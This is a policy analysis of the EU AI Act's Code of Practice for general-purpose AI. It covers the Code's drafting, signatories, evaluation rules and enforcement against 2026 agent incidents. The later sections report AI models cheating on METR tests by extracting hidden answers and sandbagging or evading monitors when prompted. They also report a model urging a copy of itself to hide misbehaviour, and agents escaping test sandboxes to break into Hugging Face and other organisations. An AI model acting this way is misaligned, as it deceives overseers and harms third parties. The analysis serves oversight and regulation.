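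Providers could not rely on the Code until the Commission and the AI Board had found it adequate. They did so in the last days before 2 August, according to *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, a blog post by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that had taken part in the drafting. By then the Code was about three months late, which used up all the time the Act had set aside for companies to prepare. The Commission had asked existing providers to sign before 1 August, so they had about three weeks to study the final text and had to decide before the assessment was finished. The duties still applied on time, but the lenient first year made up for the lost preparation.

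The Code's three-month delay is short compared with the delay in updating the compute threshold. This is probably because the Code, unlike the threshold update, had a legal deadline, a fallback that companies disliked and a date on which the duties would start whether or not the Code was ready.

### What changed on outside evaluators and the list of risks

The drafts differed most on which risks providers have to assess. Each listed risk comes with its own evaluations, so providers have a reason to want a short list.

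The first draft had a separate section that sorted systemic risks into types, including large-scale discrimination. In the second draft, the chairs merged it into the rules for upper-tier providers. The AI Office added a note there saying that the Act itself defines systemic risk and suggesting that this material might fit better in Commission guidelines. The note reflected a disagreement about who should draw up the list, since experts and companies negotiate the Code, whereas the Commission writes its guidelines alone.

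The third draft moved the list to an appendix and split it. Signatories had to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. Discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights went on a second list, which signatories only had to consider. Civil society groups and some of the members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this made the protection of rights optional.

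In the final Code the four risks remain compulsory, and signatories must also follow a structured process to identify others, which includes considering risks to fundamental rights. Partnership on AI welcomed the change as a sign that the drafters had listened. It is still a compromise with the critics, because signatories must consider risks to rights but not necessarily test for them, and each company decides for itself whether such a risk is serious enough to count as systemic.

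The dispute over outside evaluators had the opposite outcome. The third draft included independent external assessment among its sixteen commitments for upper-tier providers. Google and Meta had argued in early 2025 that the drafts went beyond the Act's requirements. On outside testing they had a reasonable legal point, because Article 55 never mentions external evaluators and a recital treats internal and independent external testing as alternatives. The best reply is that a company has an interest in the result of its own tests, and that Article 55 requires evaluations to reflect the state of the art, which arguably includes independent checks.

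The final Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments. External assessment is no longer one of them, but the detailed rules for evaluations still require it, with exceptions. Partnership on AI was pleased that the requirement had been kept at all. It asked for later versions to give more detail on outside evaluation before and after release, and to include a safe harbour (legal protection for evaluators who test a model in good faith).

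Neither side got everything it wanted. The final text is shorter and easier to follow than the third draft, but it is hard to say whether it is better. The process did at least show the disagreements in public drafts, so people outside the provider workshops could see what had changed and object.

### Who signed and who stayed out

By September 2026 the Commission's page on the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, listed 21 companies that had signed in full. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer. Many of the others are smaller European firms, such as Fastweb, LINAGORA and Pleias, which probably have no upper-tier model. The Safety and Security chapter therefore matters in practice for perhaps fewer than ten signatories.

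Meta is the most important company not to have signed the Code. It announced its refusal on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code was published, and Khayat, a lawyer at the French firm UGGC Avocats, described the refusal as categorical. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and show the AI Office by other means that it does.

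xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter and objected to the copyright rules. It has to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. Under Article 56(7), providers of ordinary GPAI models may limit their signature to the Article 53 duties, but the paragraph does not cover a company that wants only the safety part. The Commission accepted the signature anyway, and its guidelines treat opting out of a chapter as losing the benefits for that chapter alone.

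In practice, the Code therefore now works as three codes. This could make updates easier, since the experts wrote the chapters separately and the AI Office could presumably revise the safety chapter without reopening the dispute over copyright. It also lets a company choose the chapters it likes, and the next company to do so might choose the copyright chapter over the safety chapter.

The Code has done well as a voluntary instrument. Of the best-known American developers, only Meta has not signed up to the safety chapter. The Code's weakness is that the companies agreed to a particular text, and the Commission cannot change that text for them.

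### How the AI Office develops the Code without rewriting it

The signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to apply the Code consistently. It first met on 30 January 2026, more than six months after the Code came out, and again on 13 and 27 March. On 27 March the participants discussed harmful manipulation and how companies should forecast when their models will reach the next risk tier. Each company defines its risk tiers, which are levels of capability or risk, in its own safety framework, and has to take further precautions when a model reaches one. A forecast gives the company time to prepare those precautions.

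The fourth meeting took place on 17 July. *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), a report by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, describes three topics, including monitoring after release and copyright. The AI Office explained how analysing the way people use a model can help assess systemic risk and complement the tests a company runs before release. The copyright discussion concerned what companies have to disclose about the web crawlers that collect their training data.

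The third topic, "marginal-risk" clauses, was the most consequential. Some companies' safety frameworks include these clauses, which apply when a competitor has already deployed a system that may be unsafe and let the company go further with its own model than it otherwise would. The reasoning is that another dangerous model adds little risk when a similar one is already available. But if every company has such a clause, the least careful developer effectively sets the standard for all of them, even though the reasoning may hold for a single release. The AI Office's position was that companies should use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

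That is a sensible position, but its legal status is unclear. The AI Office expressed it in a meeting with the companies concerned, and CADE's summary does not explain what counts as exceptional or which safeguards would be enough. If a signatory relied on such a clause next year, it could point out that it had signed only the July 2025 text, and the AI Office would have to argue from that text or from Article 55.

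The July meeting appears to be the latest on public record. The Taskforce met three times in two months, but only one meeting is on record for the following eight months. It may have held others without announcing them, or the AI Office may have needed its staff for enforcement once its power to impose fines began in August.

*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026), published on 28 October, studies how to interpret Commitment 8 of the Code, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. Measure 8.1 requires providers to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving independent assurance that the management works. Measure 8.2 requires them to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, and Measure 8.3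 deals with a healthy risk culture.

The study uses the ordinary methods of legal interpretation, starting with the wording of each measure, then the surrounding text and related law, and then the purpose. It also applies the EU principles of proportionality and *effet utile*, under which a rule should be read so that it has a practical effect. After comparing the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries, it sets priorities for companies and provides a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, the measure found to need the most clarification.

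The checklist is probably more useful to a compliance department than the Code itself, because it shows what to do first. But it came late, more than fifteen months after signatories began working with Commitment 8 and almost three months after the Commission became able to fine them. At that pace, covering the other nine safety commitments would take a long time, unless the Commission has several studies under way at once. The study also only interprets the Code, so it can explain what "risk ownership" means but cannot add a fifth responsibility to the list.

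The same limit applies to the Taskforce. The AI Office can use it to explain how to monitor a model after release, because the Code already requires monitoring, but not to add a compulsory risk or require a kind of test that no measure covers. If evaluation practice develops in ways the drafters did not foresee, the Code itself has to be revised.

### When the text itself can change

The first draft of the Code, which the European Commission published in November 2024, had no section on how to review and update it, but promised to add one later. The third draft recommended regular reviews to the AI Office.

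The Commission has since committed the AI Office to reviewing the Code at least every two years. The Office may propose a streamlined process for reviews and updates, and may also facilitate earlier formal updates in response to new technology, changes in the risks or experience with the Act. Counting from the Code's publication in July 2025, the first review is due by July 2027. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have started a formal revision or published a timetable for one, and in September its page still offered the original three chapters.

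After a review, any revision would still have to be drafted. If the AI Office began in July 2027 and took as long as it did the first time, from kick-off to publication, the new text would appear in April 2028, nearly three years after the original. The Commission and the Board would then have to assess it. A streamlined process could be much shorter, especially for a single chapter, but nobody has yet described what it would involve.

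Signatories would also have to agree to any new text, which the Commission will share "for their consideration" and invite them to sign. A company that preferred the old version could decline, and the Commission has not explained whether it could then keep relying on that version. If it could, two editions of the Code would be in use at once, and companies would be drawn to the less demanding one. Otherwise, each revision would give every signatory a chance to leave. The AI Office's best protection against either outcome is that non-signatories would have to compare their measures with the new text anyway.

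This makes the Code slower to update than it looks, because the AI Office has to write something that the companies will sign again.

### Speed against openness and binding force

The AI Office can change its interpretation of the Code without a consultation, a vote or new signatures. It can present a reading at one meeting, hear objections and adjust it by the next. Some mechanism of this kind is necessary, because evaluation methods change too fast for a text reopened every two years. The companies at these meetings also know the technical problems best, and they may speak more frankly there than in a plenary with a thousand people.

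The process is considerably less open now, though. More than 1,400 participants were involved in the drafting, which produced three public drafts, and outside pressure changed how the Code treated fundamental rights. The AI Office chairs the Taskforce, whose members are companies that signed the Code. Partnership on AI and the other groups that commented on the drafts have no comparable way to respond to a Taskforce position on marginal-risk clauses. Meta did not sign, so it is also excluded, although the AI Office will judge its measures against a Code that other companies are helping to interpret.

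Readings agreed in this way also have little binding force. They work because the AI Office both chairs the meetings and enforces the law, which gives companies good reason to follow them. In a serious dispute, however, a company's lawyers would ask where the requirement was written down, and the Commission would again have to argue over what Article 55 means by the state of the art.

The Commission has reserved the right to issue guidance on concepts in the Code. Guidance would be less than a full revision but, unlike a private meeting, would be written and public. If the Commission had started work on guidance for the marginal-risk clauses after the July meeting and kept to the pace of its 2025 guidelines on GPAI models, the guidance would have been ready by mid-October.

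## What the Code says about testing models, and whether it has kept pace

Because revising the Code is slow, a lot depends on how its drafters worded the testing rules in July 2025. Those rules are mainly in Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3 of the Safety and Security chapter, and they go much further than Article 55. The experts who drafted the chapter expected it to cover only 5 to 15 providers, according to a statement that appears with the text in *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. That small number helps explain why the requirements for each provider are so heavy.

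### What an evaluation has to include

Under Measure 3.2, signatories must run "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" for every systemic risk they identify. They can choose among benchmarks, question sets, longer practical tasks, red-teaming (adversarial testing) and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model's help. Some testing must be open-ended, so that evaluators may find behaviour they did not think to look for.

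A company must complete this full assessment before it places the model on the market. During development it runs lighter tests at points it chooses, such as when training reaches a given amount of compute, and these tests need not meet Appendix 3. The strictest rules therefore apply to a model that is almost ready for release. Appendix 3 also has no rule on keeping a model inside its test environment. This gap became a practical problem in 2026, when AI agents got out of their test environments.

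Appendix 3.1 requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which the glossary divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its result is accurate for the setting in which evaluators ran it. They can show this by using large samples, repeating runs, reading transcripts closely and keeping test questions out of the training data. A test has external validity if its result is a fair guide to what the model does outside the test. A result is reproducible if other researchers get the same one from the same data, code and conditions. The glossary's methods for showing these three qualities are suggestions, and a company can use others.

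Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, which means bringing out a model's abilities during testing. It is probably the most important part, because weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Companies must use state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the risk that evaluators miss what the model can do, and must also reduce the risk that the model deceives them, for example by sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). The appendix suggests giving the model more computing time per answer, better tools, fine-tuning and better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it work through many steps.

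The appendix adds two minimum standards. Evaluators must at least match the skill of the people who would misuse the model in the company's risk scenarios, and they must test the model with the kind of tools and software that the company expects customers to use. The company writes the scenarios itself, so the first standard depends heavily on who it imagines the misusers to be. The chapter's rules on protecting models from theft are more exact. They define a non-state attack as the work of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Appendix 3.2 has no such definition, so a company whose scenarios feature amateurs can justify much less effort than one whose scenarios feature a professional gang.

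Appendix 3.3 requires companies to test a model's safeguards, such as filters and training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, by attacking them. The more the decision to release a model depends on its safeguards, the more thorough the tests must be. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety framework. The case for releasing Astra therefore depends heavily on its safeguards, which means they need a great deal of testing. OpenAI checked the model against jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) from earlier testing and ran new rounds of automated attacks.

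Appendix 3.4 requires evaluation teams to have technical skill and knowledge of the risk in question. They must have adequate access to the model, which can include its internal activations, its written reasoning (the "chain of thought") and a version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, computing power and engineering help to fix bugs that would lower the model's scores.

Companies must also bring in independent external evaluators, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, usually an older one that has already been through the full process or was on the market before the Code. The second is for a company that searched early for qualified evaluators but failed to appoint any. That company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the lack of external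 evaluators in its Model Report, where it explains its risk assessment to the AI Office.

Measure 3.5 adds free access for outside evaluators after a model's release. Companies promise not to retaliate against evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as leaving user data alone and reporting vulnerabilities responsibly. This is a narrow version of the safe harbour that Partnership on AI wanted, and a company's promise protects researchers less than a law would.

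### Fixed numbers and a moving standard

The testing rules contain a handful of specific numbers, and most of them are examples.

| Subject | What the text fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Some open-ended testing | Everything else, at "state of the art" or better |
| Elicitation | A match with likely misusers and expected use | The techniques, at "state of the art" or better |
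| Evaluators' qualifications | A PhD, a published test method or three years' work, as indications | The right mix of skills |
| Time for evaluation | At least 20 business days, as an example | How much longer a new method needs |
| Search for outside evaluators | A public call of 20 business days, as an example | What counts as an early search |
| Evidence for the AI Office | All relevant results and at least five random samples per evaluation | How many more samples the AI Office requests |
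| Repeat reports | Every six months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions | What counts as a "reasonable" time for other updates |

The chapter's numbers concern only resources and paperwork. It names no benchmark and sets no pass mark or minimum computing budget, so whether a test is good enough depends almost entirely on what "state of the art" means.

The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that providers of the most advanced models accept among themselves as the best at a given time. Companies therefore cannot lower the standard by all testing badly, and a university or government institute can raise it with a method that no company uses yet.

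The rule updates without any vote, consultation or new signature. If a research group publishes a better way of detecting sandbagging in March, a company releasing a model in June has to use that method or one at least as good. If the new method also undermines the safety case for a model already on the market, Measure 7.6 requires the company to update its Model Report. One of the chapter's recitals allows an exception when an older method can conclusively rule out the risk.

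The six-monthly report is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because a company can skip it if the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed. Better tests alone do not trigger a report. For that, the company has to notice that the new method undermines its earlier reasoning, and it has little incentive to do so.

The company is also the first to decide what counts as the state of the art. Measure 10.1 requires it to record why it chose a particular method and to give that record to the AI Office on request. The AI Office can disagree, in an individual case or through the Signatory Taskforce, and signatories accept that they should read the chapter in line with the AI Office's guidance. The Court of Justice would make the final decision in a dispute.

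That leaves a lot of room for argument between the company's choice and a court ruling. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) addressed the question in April, more than nine months after the Code came out. The paper has seventeen authors, which suggests how much work it takes to interpret a phrase that each signatory has to apply for itself.

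### When a test runs out of hard tasks

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do unaided has run into trouble since the Code was published. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a tracker kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It estimates how long each task in a set takes a human expert, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form the curve is

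p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because the chance is one half when t = h.

The method needs tasks that the model sometimes fails. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR calls its measurements above that length unreliable. Suppose a model completes four of those five, and each takes a person exactly 16 hours. Its time horizon is 64 hours if b = 1 and 32 hours if b = 2. Shorter tasks provide little evidence about which value is right, because the model passes nearly all of them.

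In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that its time-horizon estimates were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models exhausted the tasks. It had just corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but changed those of older models less.

The Code has no specific rule for a company that cannot find a hard enough test, although it has one for a company that cannot find a qualified outside evaluator. A company that used the best available test could fairly claim to have used state-of-the-art methods, even if the people who built the test distrust the result. Measure 4.1 requires the company to allow a safety margin for the limits of its assessments, so an uninformative test should make it more cautious about release, but the company decides how large the margin is.

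Cheating makes the measurement even harder. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

When METR counted these attempts as failures, which is its standard practice, it estimated Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding them raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes raised it above 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models.

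Suppose a company had set its next risk tier at 40 hours. Sol would fall below the tier under the standard scoring and above it under the other two. The Code does not specify which scoring to use, and each is defensible. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the software task, but it has shown some skill at finding weaknesses in a computer system, which matters for cyberattacks. It has also shown that it will break rules, and the Code lists lawlessness among the tendencies that companies should consider as sources of risk.

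The company must at least describe its scoring to the AI Office and submit five random samples from each relevant evaluation. If a model cheats in one run out of ten, the chance that none of the five samples contains cheating is 0.9^5, or 59%. The company must also submit any transcript that materially informs its understanding of the risk, but it decides which ones do.

The suggested 20 business days may also be out of date. Timing a human expert on a single task at Sol's middle estimate of 71 hours would take almost nine working days. Twenty days may be enough to run existing tests, but hardly enough to build new ones with tasks this long.

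### Models that recognise tests and hide their reasoning

The drafters anticipated models that notice they are being tested. The glossary's definition of deception includes a model "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing", and Appendix 3.2 requires companies to minimise the risk of such deception. Two months after the Code came out, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, published work on models that recognise tests.

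The Code's wording is less clear about a model that behaves better during a test, such as one that cheats in ordinary use but not when a task looks artificial. This is not underperformance, and the model may have no plan to mislead anyone. The requirement of external validity should still cover this behaviour, because a test that produces unusually good behaviour is a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. However, the Code cannot supply a reliable method for detecting the problem.

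In June, METR observed that Sol often reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI also shared incidents with METR, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that these problems were visible. It would worry more if future models showed far fewer of them, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks evaluators could not determine whether this had happened through tests before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

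Appendix 3 entitles outside evaluators to suitable access to the model, relevant training data and past results, but it does not mention a company's records of how the model behaves in internal use. An evaluator could argue that the list is open-ended, because the glossary treats any list after the word "including" as a minimum. OpenAI gave METR some of this information voluntarily, but the Code gives an evaluator no clear right to demand it from a less willing company.

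METR's independence is also open to question, because it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR reported that the review was meant to catch confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The Code requires outside evaluators to reach their conclusions free from the company's control. Under Measure 7.4, a company includes their reports in its Model Report only so far as this respects existing confidentiality obligations and leaves the evaluators in control of publishing their findings. The measure does not expressly bar an agreement like METR's, which gives the company a right of review. For testing after release, Measure 3.5 normally lets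 a company delay publication by no more than 30 business days, but Appendix 3.5 sets no such limit for evaluations before release.

Evaluators have often read a model's written reasoning to judge whether it was trying, but this is becoming harder. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations undetected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

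OpenAI produced these results by instructing the model to evade its monitors. It also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall, and saw no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking text. The evasion results are still serious, and they are more credible because OpenAI published them about its own flagship product.

The July 2025 text handles the reporting of this well. Measure 7.5 requires companies to tell the AI Office about material changes in the risk landscape, and one of its examples is a chain of thought that people find harder to read. Astra's chain of thought may still be readable, since the problem is what the model leaves out, but the measure's purpose clearly covers such omissions.

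The glossary is more likely to mislead. It lists several ways to show internal validity, including reasoning traces that evaluators can read and that represent the model's "inner workings". A company could present clean traces as evidence that its model was trying, but a capable model can underperform without leaving anything suspicious in them. The traces are good evidence only if they are representative, which evaluators can no longer assume.

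Tying a duty to the state of the art creates a more general difficulty, because the standard can weaken when models improve faster than the methods for testing them. If the best available check for sandbagging catches fewer cases than it did a year earlier, a company that uses it still meets the standard. Appendix 3.2 requires companies to minimise the risk of deception but does not specify how much risk may remain.

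### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that an agent has to learn by playing, without instructions. It is an unusually clear public example of how elicitation changes a result, though it does not measure a dangerous ability. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, which summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

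Five weeks later the benchmark's organisers tested Astra both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the Standard harness, which is the same for every company, and for a Provider Adapter harness that uses OpenAI's own context management. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
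|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than at maximum effort in the standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

Suppose the games did measure a dangerous ability and the provider's safety framework set the next risk tier at 80%. The provider reports 62.7%, so it stays below that tier.

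The provider could defend that figure as rigorous. ARC Prize designed the Standard harness to compare every company's model on the same terms, and it has published its testing code, so others can repeat the procedure. The provider could add that the Standard harness leaves the model to keep visible notes, while the adapter preserves a reasoning state that ARC Prize cannot see. Evaluators who care about internal validity have some reason to prefer a test they can inspect.

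An outside evaluator would point to Appendix 3.2, which requires the test to match the model's expected use. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex and recommends them to developers, so ordinary customers will have them, as will anyone who misuses the model through the same interface. The evaluator has a much stronger case here, and 62.7% would be an under-elicited result. The provider could still report it for comparison with other companies' models, as long as it used the higher score to assess the risk.

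OpenAI wanted the higher score because companies like to do well on ARC-AGI-3. Providers have the opposite incentive in tests of dangerous abilities, where a high score brings extra precautions and perhaps a delayed release. OpenAI argued in July that tests should use the settings that best match real-world use. An evaluator could use the same argument against any provider, including OpenAI, that defended a low score on a test of cyberattack skills.

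The Code gives less guidance on when to stop elicitation. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness with a sandbox for running code, in which Astra wrote its own planners and search programs for each game. Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for building AI agents, claims that its software raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. This figure deserves some caution because it comes from the vendor. If it holds up, someone other than the model's developer can close most of the gap.

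Appendix 3.2 covers integrations that the company plans or is considering, and those it knows of for similar models. That would probably include a public toolkit the company had heard of, but the company does not have to predict future toolkits. An evaluator could always suggest another harness, and the company could reply that it had already used its 20 days.

The benchmark also shows a weakness in the exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. Astra scores between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter, whatever its reasoning effort, so a considerably stronger successor would score about the same. The company must also have no other reason to think the new model riskier, and a benchmark this easy arguably no longer counts as state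 of the art. Even so, similar scores on such an easy test are poor evidence for skipping outside evaluation.

Comparing scores from different harnesses is another easy mistake. Much of the coverage in September compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness, and TNW admitted that its launch story had done the same. The exemption does not explicitly require both models to run in the same harness. A company could make its new model look no more capable than its predecessor by testing the new one in the weaker harness, although this would probably breach the elicitation rules, which also apply to these benchmarks.

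### Company practice and the case for open wording

Comparisons of the Code with what companies do are limited. The best-known early one, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), compares leading companies' commitments and practices with the third draft rather than the final Code, which was published on 10 July 2025, one day before the paper.

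Future of Life Institute's later *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the reported practice of eight companies with the final wording of Appendix 3.2. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, it records flexible limits on how much text the model could produce in cyber tests, and results that allowed five attempts at some questions on biological and other weapons. Its companion, *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), compares the companies' reported use of outside evaluators with Appendices 3.4 and 3.5.

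Four of the eight companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) have signed the safety chapter. The tables compare the other four, Meta and three Chinese developers, with rules they never accepted. This makes the tables more useful for judging the industry than for judging compliance. The models are from 2025, so the tables predate all of the 2026 findings above.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) covers more companies but uses a different standard. It scores the published safety policies of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. A company with a good written policy could score well even if it tests its models poorly.

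Under the Code, the AI Office receives companies' full Model Reports, including test results and elicitation methods. The public gets a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office is therefore the only body that can compare most companies' testing with Appendix 3 in any detail.

Industry has mainly complained that the Code is too specific. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted Boniface de Champris of the trade group CCIA Europe calling the final version overly prescriptive, although he accepted that the drafters had streamlined the safety measures. During the drafting, lobbyists also warned against locking in practices that were still changing quickly.

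Later events have mostly supported the drafters' choice of open wording for the testing rules. If the Code had required METR's task set by name in July 2025, companies would now be running a test that METR itself does not trust for the strongest models. If it had required a single neutral harness, it would have locked in the under-elicitation that OpenAI complained about. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) similarly notes that voluntary safety frameworks may be easier to adapt, but it also calls their voluntary nature a possible limitation and cites a study that found companies inconsistent in keeping earlier promises.

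However, open wording needs a regulator that keeps up with the research, and the people who wrote the chapter doubted that the EU had one. In a statement reprinted by the Future of Life Institute, they complained that following the frontier of AI development was "nobody's job" at the AI Office. They wanted a foresight unit to do this and a safety unit of 100 staff. They also recommended continuous guidance on compliance as AI developed and, for rare emergencies, updates to the Code that could take effect immediately.

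The Commission has reserved the right to issue guidance, which could include a short, dated note on which elicitation methods the AI Office currently considers state of the art. Both sides could then cite the note in a dispute like the one over the two harnesses. Companies might treat it as a complete list of requirements, so the AI Office would need to revise it often, probably several times a year.

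## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the AI Office's first use of its powers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a US platform where developers share AI models. Three weeks later, on 2 August, the AI Office gained the power to investigate and fine GPAI providers. Neither the Act nor the Code has a specific rule on agents that attack outsiders during a test, so the AI Office has had to work out what it can do under the existing text.

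### Agents that left their test environments

The OpenAI agents were taking a test of cyber skills in an environment meant to isolate them. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. In an independent investigation published on 26 August, METR counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 that had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

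Anthropic made a similar disclosure at the end of July. Three of its models had entered the systems of three organisations without permission while the company was testing them, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Anthropic said it had misconfigured the evaluations, some of which dated back to April.

The Code's evaluation rules arguably make such accidents more likely, because they encourage testing models with better tools and fewer safeguards. This is the right way to find out what a model can do, but it also makes the model more able to escape the test environment. The Code's security rules do call for sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, but mainly to stop a model from copying itself out or sabotaging the company, rather than to protect third parties from a test.

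Lawmakers disagree about whether the Act's drafters foresaw such incidents. Valérie Hayer, a French member of the European Parliament, said in September that Parliament "couldn't even conceive of" what AI can now do. Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act for Parliament, thinks the law did anticipate agents going rogue and worries instead about its enforcement. Benifei has a point, since loss of control is one of the four risks that every signatory of the Code must assess. But *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) argued two months before the Hugging Face attack that the Act was not written with agents in mind.

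### Whether the Act covers tests before release

Whether the Act applies depends on when a company places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time, whether for payment or free. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before that point. The definition of a GPAI model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

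On the narrow reading, a company has no Article 55 duties for a model that exists only in its laboratory, whatever the model does there. Benifei and three other members of Parliament take this view, saying the rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* They were arguing for the AI liability rules that the Commission has shelved, and a gap in the Act helps their case. The Act's wording still supports their reading, because Article 2(8) sets the scope of the whole Act.

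The Commission rejects the narrow reading. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that the Commission can enforce the law against any provider "starting from the testing phase" if the provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market. Article 55(1)(b) supports this view, because it requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development as well as its release and use. The word "development" would have very little effect if Article 2(8) excluded everything before release. The recitals refer to measures along a model's entire life cycle and to serious incidents caused by its "development or use". Under the Commission's guidelines and the Code, some duties also apply before release.

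The Commission's argument is vulnerable because recitals and guidelines can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. If the Court of Justice found that Article 2(8) plainly excluded a test, a recital could not bring that test within the Act's scope.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, took a position in between, telling AFP that developers must have addressed safety risks by the time a model reaches the market. On this view, the AI Office cannot act while a model is in the laboratory, but once the company releases it, the AI Office can ask how the company tested it and what went wrong. This reading fits both articles fairly well. It gives a company little reason to worry about a model it never releases in the EU.

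The answer may also differ between incidents. The Article 2(8) exclusion covers only tests before release, so it does not help a company whose model was already on sale in the EU when it escaped during a later test. The Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model, so it could argue that the exclusion also does not cover an unreleased version built on a released model, though a company would contest that.

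Article 2(8) also does not exclude "testing in real world conditions" from the Act, but this gives only limited support for covering an agent inside another company's systems. Such an agent is clearly operating in the real world, but the Act uses the phrase for planned tests of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody planned to test an agent on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face is an American company, so an attack on it may not meet Regnier's separate condition about the internal market. Such an attack might affect European customers, but the Commission would have to show that.

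The New York Times called this "a murky area for enforcement" in a September report that also ran in The Indian Express as *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*. That seems right. The narrow reading is stronger for models that a company keeps to itself, while the Commission's is stronger for companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that already sell upper-tier models in the EU and develop new ones from them. Neither appears to have publicly relied on the exclusion. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen says both have reported incidents to the AI Office, although a company can do so as a precaution without conceding that the law required it.

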